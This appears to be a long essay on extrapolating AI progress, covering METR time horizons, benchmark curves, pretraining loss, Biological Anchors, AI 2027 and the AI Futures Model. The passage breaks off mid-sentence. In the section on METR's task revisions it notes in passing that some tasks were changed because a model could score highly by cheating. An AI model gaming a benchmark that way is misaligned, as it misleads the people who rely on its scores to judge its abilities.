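Many forecasters in these surveys and debates started from a graph of past progress and then adjusted the trend by judgment. A pure extrapolation skips the adjustment, so anyone with the same data can repeat it and check it once the forecast date arrives.

### From past data to a forecast

The forecaster needs a quantity that people have measured in the same way for several years, and a scale on which its past values lie close to a straight line. For anything that multiplies by a steady factor each year, the right scale is logarithmic. If y₀ is the current value and D is the doubling time, the projected value after time t is

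y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/D).

The slope of the line gives D. The range around the forecast should widen with time, because a small error in D compounds.

Estimates of growth in computing power show how large that error can become. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that the computing power used in AI training doubled about every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, cites a later estimate of three- to fourfold growth a year. If growth was fourfold a year after 2018, projecting the older trend for another six years would have given a figure more than 500 times too high, even if that trend accurately described 2012 to 2018.

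Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would grow about 1,100-fold between 2022 and 2030, which companies may be unable to afford. But the XPT's participants forecast too little growth. They expected the most expensive run of 2030 to cost no more than about $180 million, and would have been more accurate if they had extrapolated even a much slower trend.

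### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Benchmark scores need a different curve. They usually rise slowly while models can solve almost nothing, quickly in the middle of the range, and slowly again when only the hardest questions remain. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, is a straight line if the forecaster plots the logarithm of the odds. For a score p,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × t.

In this made-up example, the odds of solving a question quadruple every year.

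| Year | S-curve | Straight line through years 1 and 2 | Straight line through years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | −40% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% | −10% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 19% | 80% |
| 6 | 94% | 23% | 110% |

A forecaster who extends a straight line from the first two years predicts a score of 15% in year 4, but the actual score is 50%. The Hypermind forecasters missed by about that much on MATH. A straight line drawn from the middle of the curve is accurate for one more year, then gives a score above 100%.

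An S-curve helps only if the forecaster knows where it levels off. When all the data come from the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A benchmark's ceiling may also be below 100%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped rising near 80%, and a model that solved every problem in the original FrontierMath Tier 4 could have lost points because many of the problems had errors.

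Average scores across many tasks are easier to extrapolate than scores on single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen used the relation between scores and training compute to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points for a score that combined many tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score was presumably easier to predict because unexpected jumps and stalls on different tasks partly cancel out.

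In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues used a formula to project that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about 6 points lower. The median forecast from AI Digest's respondents was 88%, too high by nearly the same amount.

### How METR measures time horizons

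Time horizons have no such ceiling, because there can always be a longer task, and this makes them attractive for long extrapolations. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project considers them the best benchmark for projecting progress to very capable AI and uses them to forecast when research will be automated.

For METR's original measurements, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six are short tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning problems that take about eight hours each. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

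METR then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success on a task of length t:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.86, a model with a time horizon of one hour has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% ones, but the 80% figure isn't an independent check because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

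Finally, they plotted the time horizons of 13 leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale. From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had reached about 50 minutes. Extending the trend, they projected that models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. By the time of the conference version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes.

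### Revisions to the doubling time

In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could get a high score by cheating. The table gives the doubling times that METR (2026) calculated with each set. METR did not rerun models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns.

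| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time since 2023 became 20% shorter, mostly because the tasks had changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the trend line, fell by 57% and 35%, while the estimate for GPT-5, near the end, rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty, so the doubling time depends partly on the choice of tasks.

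The choice of period affects the projection more than the choice of tasks does. In January 2026, a forecaster who used all the data would have projected 3.6-fold growth over the next year, while one who used only the models since 2024 would have projected 17-fold growth.

### The seven-month trend after 20 months

A time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about 7 hours after 20 months if it doubled every seven months, as in the published trend, and to 32 hours if it doubled every four. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.2 months and is nearly four times what the published trend predicted.

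The comparison is imperfect because METR used new and harder tasks in November. If the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, 27 hours understates the growth. But few people can spend several days on a test problem, so METR may also have misjudged how long the tasks take people. 27 hours is also the highest of several noisy estimates, so it is probably too high.

The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the revised tasks ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Growth to 27 hours implies a doubling time of 3.5 months from the lower limit and 5.1 months from the upper. Both are shorter than seven months, so the seven-month trend probably still holds only if several estimates are wrong in the same direction.

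METR had given a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days for the long-run doubling time. Over 20 months, those limits give task lengths of about 7 to 14 hours, still well short of 27. The interval allowed for an unlucky choice of tasks, but not for a change in the pace of AI progress.

An extrapolation can fail because it assumed the wrong shape from the start, like the early straight line in the benchmark example, or because a correctly fitted trend later changed pace. The second seems to have happened here. The doubling time since 2019 was the same with both sets of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a possible speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI also finds faster progress on several other measures from about the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

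A better curve can fix the wrong shape, but past data may show no sign of a coming change in slope, so the forecaster has to judge whether one is likely and widen the forecast range. *METR Time Horizons* tried this in early 2026. It put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, which shows no slowdown so far. If that rate continues, the time horizon will reach one working month around September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 projection.

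### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

By early March, Cotra had raised her January forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 hours. Her main reason was METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She also cited the model's results on the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which it had solved at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

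To grow from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining ten months, the time horizon had to double about every 3.3 months, only slightly faster than the pace METR later found. The starting point was the weaker part of the forecast, because applying the same growth to the two ends of METR's confidence interval gives 44 and 550 hours. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that some METR staff thought noise had inflated the recent estimates, and that the model's 80% time horizon was close to the existing trend.

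If the time horizon grows from 27 hours at METR's November rate, it will be about 35 hours at the end of the year. That is within Cotra's January range and about a third of her March forecast. The March forecast was for tasks like those in METR's older set, so this comparison may understate its accuracy. Still, Cotra seems to have given slightly too little weight to the recent acceleration in January, and then too much to one noisy measurement in March.

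Cotra also questioned whether a time horizon of several months would mean much. People usually split a months-long software project into shorter pieces, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Cotra thinks this probably wouldn't work fully, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project.

### Small samples and uncertain task lengths

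In 2025, the best models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four. Solving one or two more tasks could have raised its time horizon considerably. Small samples remained a problem after the revision, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the rest.

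These gaps affect the trend less than they affect the estimated time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every time horizon is too high by the same factor, the trend line moves up without getting steeper. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error moves a projected date by only about four months.

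An error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

METR's fitted curve may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

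This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, but not the growth from one hour to 27 hours, all of which came after the flat stretch.

*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that METR's method may produce an exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves give an exponential trend too, because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a raw score of about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Claude Opus 4.5 had around twice the time horizon (with METR's original tasks). Whether that is a small advance or a doubling depends on whether task length is the right measure of ability.

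### Benchmark tasks and practical work

Companies train their models on the kinds of task that METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of METR's one-to-four-hour tasks came from cybersecurity contests and machine learning, and that OpenAI had openly worked on both. The post argues that progress on the subjects companies concentrate on may not carry over to others, though it does not claim that they targeted METR's results.

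Epoch AI's results give this objection some support. An index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. One of the original paper's main authors acknowledges, in a note for METR, that companies can train on anything a computer can grade. To avoid overestimating practical ability, METR would have to use tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which is hard.

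Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. The same author reports that they are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen. If time horizons for both software and screen-based tasks double every seven months, screen-based tasks lag by about three to four years. If they double every four months, the lag is about two years. An accurate extrapolation for software can therefore give a date years too early for AI that can do most jobs.

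Even within software, a task's measured length depends on whose time METR counts. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. So a model that can do a contractor's eight-hour task might save the maintainer less than two hours. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though scores on messy and tidy tasks had improved at similar rates.

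METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A fixed gap between tests and practical work would only make the forecast date later. The 33- to 41-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI and Google would add about a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time. But Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, METR's trend is too steep for practical work, and adding a fixed number of years won't correct the forecast.

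### The recent fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on pretraining loss, a measure that doesn't depend on task length. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of many such probabilities. A model that always gave the correct word a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51.

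*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on code the company had set aside for testing. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model assigned to the correct piece of text rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterwards.

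Nobody could have predicted this break by extending the earlier line. The flat line before 2026 was also a poor guide to what models could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5, an earlier model than GPT-5.2, already had a time horizon about 60 times that of GPT-4. Most of the gain came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that the reinforcement learning that follows doesn't affect loss.

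The break may not mean that AI research as a whole has sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little test data.

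Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which could keep an improvement in pretraining from showing up in the indexes.

Future models will help to distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI has mostly been catching up, the fall in loss should slow during 2027 towards its average since 2022 of roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate. If pretraining research has become permanently faster, loss should keep falling by 0.15 a year or more.

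## Models that build a date for transformative AI from parts

Forecasting the arrival of transformative AI from a trend in pretraining loss or task length also requires an estimate of the loss or task length at which AI would become transformative. Composite models add that estimate.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the most influential of these models, Biological Anchors, in 2020. It measures AI progress by training compute. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system at the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

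Nobody knew how many operations transformative AI would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. Some start from the computing capacity of the human brain and vary with how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years. The highest guess is the computation done by all animal brains over all of evolution. Cotra weighted each guess by how plausible it seemed.

She then estimated how much compute the largest training run would have in each future year. This is the money a company spends on the run, multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so Cotra counted them as extra compute:

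effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates add up. Suppose the remaining gap is G orders of magnitude, spending and hardware together close h of them a year, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every d years. The wait in years is then

T = G / (h + 0.30/d),

where 0.30 is the logarithm of 2. The table uses G = 10 and h = 0.5.

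| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Orders of magnitude a year from algorithms | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 0.13 | 16 years |
| 16 months | 0.23 | 14 years |
| 8 months | 0.45 | 10.5 years |

The full model uses a range of values for the gap. For each year, Cotra calculated the chance that the available compute would be enough, given the weights on the guesses. That chance reached 50% in about 2050.

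### The error in algorithmic progress

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post-mortem on Astral Codex Ten, finds that most of Cotra's premises held up. Companies built the giant data centers, AI improved mainly through compute, and researchers could express better algorithms as a multiple of compute. It still concludes that the date was about twenty years too late, and attributes the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

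The figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked the growth rates in Cotra's model and in a successor by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient, a threefold gain. Their estimates for spending and hardware prices were close, but they ignored the possibility that companies would train models for longer. Altogether, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference.

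Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study that found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim directly at a system nobody has built, as they can at a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

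The table above gives a rough estimate of how much each mistake mattered. Moving from the published 16 months to 2.3 years, roughly as Cotra did, adds about two years to the wait. Using 16 months when the true figure was about 8 adds more than three years, so a forecaster who had copied the published rate would still have predicted too late a date.

All three growth-rate errors went in the same direction. This is only weak evidence of a common cause, since three unrelated errors would do so a quarter of the time. Most of the error in Cotra's date came from one bad part, not from many small errors that compounded.

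The critic Nostalgebraist argued early on that the model, despite its complexity, depended on one or two numbers. He mentioned in passing that little research supported the one for algorithms, but his main target was the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities it should have treated as uncertain. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many AI forecasters now favor.

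AGI has not arrived, so the verdict of "twenty years too late" is a forecast, and only the growth rates can be checked so far. Astral Codex Ten compares the 2050s with current opinion, which it puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But the median LEAP expert still said 2050 in the spring of 2026. If that expert is right, Cotra's date was good even though her growth rate was wrong, which would mean she also underestimated how much compute AGI needs.

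The rerun with corrected numbers doesn't show that one parameter explains the whole error, because the model's structure changed too. Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's data into Davidson's model, which also lets AI speed up research. That addition had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043, so the corrected inputs account for 13 of the 23 years between 2053 and 2030.

Direct estimates from the same period were not clearly better. AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave 2060 for HLMI, and the forecast on Metaculus' easier AGI question moved between 2050 and 2032 during 2020. If AGI arrives around 2030, Cotra's model will have been about ten years closer than the survey. Two much older direct estimates would be closer still. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out. But people remember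 those two predictions partly because they now look accurate, and I. J. Good's predicted date of 2000 passed without AGI.

### XPT forecasts as inputs

Anyone can put other people's numbers into a composite model. When researchers put XPT superforecasters' answers into Cotra's Biological Anchors model, its date moved to about 2090. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the same answers into the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI released in 2023. The Direct Approach resembles Biological Anchors but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's training compute and its performance.

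| | Epoch AI | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Spending growth affected the date most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. XPT participants' forecasts of both now look far too low. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is 0.48 orders of magnitude, more than twice the top of either XPT range. Epoch AI later found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, which is above every range in the table, including Epoch AI's own.

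A common cause is easier to see here than in Cotra's model. Participants reasoned that very fast growth usually returns to the average, that training costs had been stuck near $10 million, and that the days of "easy money" might be over. They expected both trends to slow, so both errors made the date later.

The way Hadshar and colleagues converted the forecasts into inputs probably added to the error. The XPT question on algorithms was about matching AlexNet, the same narrow measure that had misled Cotra. One team noted that nobody had sent new entries to the public leaderboard, which is a sensible reason to expect the recorded number to stay flat but has little to do with how fast language models improve. For spending, Hadshar and colleagues calculated average growth from 2024 to 2050, so a forecaster who expected a boom until 2030 and then a plateau would appear to expect slow growth throughout.

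The same participants also estimated the chance of transformative AI directly, and their estimates were far lower than the model's. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance by 2070 and the median expert 16%, while the model gave 53% and 65% using the two groups' inputs. The survey counted transformative AI as having arrived when world output in a year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. AI could be able to do most work for years before that happened, which could explain part of the gap. But a gap of nearly 50 percentage points suggests that participants either rejected the model or had never worked out what their narrow forecasts implied.

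Their direct estimates were also inconsistent. During the tournament, the median superforecaster had put the chance of such growth by 2100 at 2.75%, lower than the later answer for 2070. Correcting the two inputs that were too low would move the model's date earlier and widen the gap with the direct estimates.

### AI 2027 and its three dates

*AI 2027* instead presents a detailed story with numbers in it. In the version that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, pass human level in the middle of that year, and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

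The team also built a timelines model to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to replace a company's best programmers. People often confuse three dates for that milestone. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. One version of the model had a median of December 2028. Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, which he had set later than the model's to allow for mistakes he had not yet found.

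Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust the story's dates using their estimate of how fast real progress has been compared with the story. At 65% of the story's pace, an event it places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 75%, it would happen in August 2027.

The overall grade of about 65% for 2025 combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the story predicted 85%. AI also sped up software research much less than predicted. Because some results were ahead of the predictions and others behind, the errors partly offset each other, unlike those of the XPT participants.

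The grade also depends on which forecast progress is compared with. Progress in METR's 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times the pace on the team's published graph, which contained an error. How the predictions are grouped also affects the grade, because seven of the 15 separate predictions were about compute, and these were mostly on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is five months of predicted progress in six months, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

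In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress had sped up, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The team also noted events that had not happened, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects.

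### titotal's criticism

After going through the timelines model's code, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in 2025 that the model's basic structure was questionable, that the team had barely tested it against data, and that their description misrepresented parts of the code.

One structural problem was a growth curve in which time horizons increase faster than exponentially. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes

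6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

With this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after five years whether it starts at one minute or one day, so a forecaster who chooses the curve has largely chosen the date. One reason to expect acceleration is that an AI that can manage any month-long project may need few new skills for a year-long one. But someone who finds the arguments for acceleration unconvincing has no reason to accept the date.

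The team first replied that the criticism did not overturn their main conclusion, and invited critics to build something better. Lifland later accepted that the criticism might shift the team's median significantly. By July 2025 he had moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would provide a smaller speedup to research in the period before it could automate all coding.

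Like Biological Anchors, the new model measures ability in effective compute, but it also feeds progress back into research. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the team calls research taste. Research effort R is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. Software efficiency S then grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R.

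Dividing by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. The parameter β measures how much harder research becomes as researchers use up the easy ideas. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep up the same pace. If better AI more than doubles R each time, progress accelerates.

The model still requires a level of effective compute at which an "automated coder" arrives, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The December version set this level from time horizons, so part of the earlier dispute applies to it too. A reader who set time horizons to grow only exponentially with effective compute got a date of 2042.

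By August 2026, the team had added two other ways of setting the level. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. The table shows how the wait changes when one of these three estimates changes.

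| Estimate | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |

All of these alternatives are plausible. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, and correcting the trend in their answers for one unusually strong model gives the doubling time of 3.5 months. The uplift of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study. METR thought the study had underestimated the effect because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Uncertainty about the present matters more here than how the goal is defined.

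Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person had guessed the parameters for all three and each method relies on the same forecast of effective compute. If that forecast is too slow, all three dates will be too late. Kokotajlo was impressed that the methods had agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident, though the team acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views.

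Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was too certain and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown problems. Lifland again set his date later than the model's, but by less than before. In August, he judged that his 2030 median for a superhuman coder had been better than the old model's forecast of December 2028.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

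New evidence reversed that judgment within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and took no payment.

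The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. One possible reason for this lower ratio is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR said it would not be surprised by a true ratio near 1.3 or near 3.

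METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors.

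Lifland and colleagues converted the two estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.3 if overall progress was 1.4 times as fast, and 2.4 if three times as fast.

In August, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. That acceleration was also about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. The speed-up of research had received one of the story's worst grades, but it now seemed to be the quantity that had moved fastest. This is a serious problem for using the overall grade to correct the date, because the parts that drive the story's later events can suddenly diverge from the rest.

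### Where the model went wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong parameters and missing mechanisms, and said they could not reach strong conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why the size of the speed-up is hard to reconcile with the estimates from August. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

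Cotra starts from the fact that training compute was growing no faster than before. If software and compute had each contributed half of past progress, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. If software had contributed two-thirds, its progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiment compute matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up. Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster.

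Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. Kokotajlo's August estimate was 2 for coding, the part of research where AI helps most. Either AI was already helping much more than he thought, or each unit of help produced more progress than the square-root rule implies.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes most of the error to his estimate of how much research labor more capable AI would add. Capabilities had risen by about two years' worth of normal progress, which added more labor than he had expected. He changed his mind only slightly about whether a shortage of compute for experiments will hold research back. Progress at twice the old speed rules out the view that extra labor is nearly useless without more compute, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

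If METR is right, the December 2025 revision moved an important assumption in the wrong direction, because the team lowered its estimate of AI's early contribution to research when the actual contribution was much larger. The team could not have found such a mistake using its three ways of setting the date for an automated coder, because all three depended on that assumption.

People who estimated the speed-up directly did not do much better. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the team had used, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. That forecast has not resolved, but a doubling at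 one company by 2026 makes 8% look low. Mowshowitz, however, was not surprised by METR's result, and notes that Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. The modelers and the direct forecasters mostly made the same error, so splitting the problem into parts did not help the modelers avoid it.

### The move to 2027

After METR's report, every member of the team who gave a forecast expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, the earliest forecast on the team had been Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. An AI that replaces every researcher would presumably also replace the programmers, so even the old model's date of December 2028, which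 Lifland had considered too early in August, now looked late.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extrapolating the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. They also used the existing AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those futures was February 2027.

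This filtering method is risky when the model has just failed, because the few futures that pass the filter are ones in which the parameters had extreme values. If the real cause of the failure was something the model leaves out, those values are wrong, and so is everything calculated from them. When the team added a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later.

It's also unclear how far a single surprising report should move a forecast. Suppose the only possibilities were a small speed-up, with a 96% chance, and a large one, with 4%. If METR's findings were ten times as likely under the large one (a made-up figure), its chance would rise to

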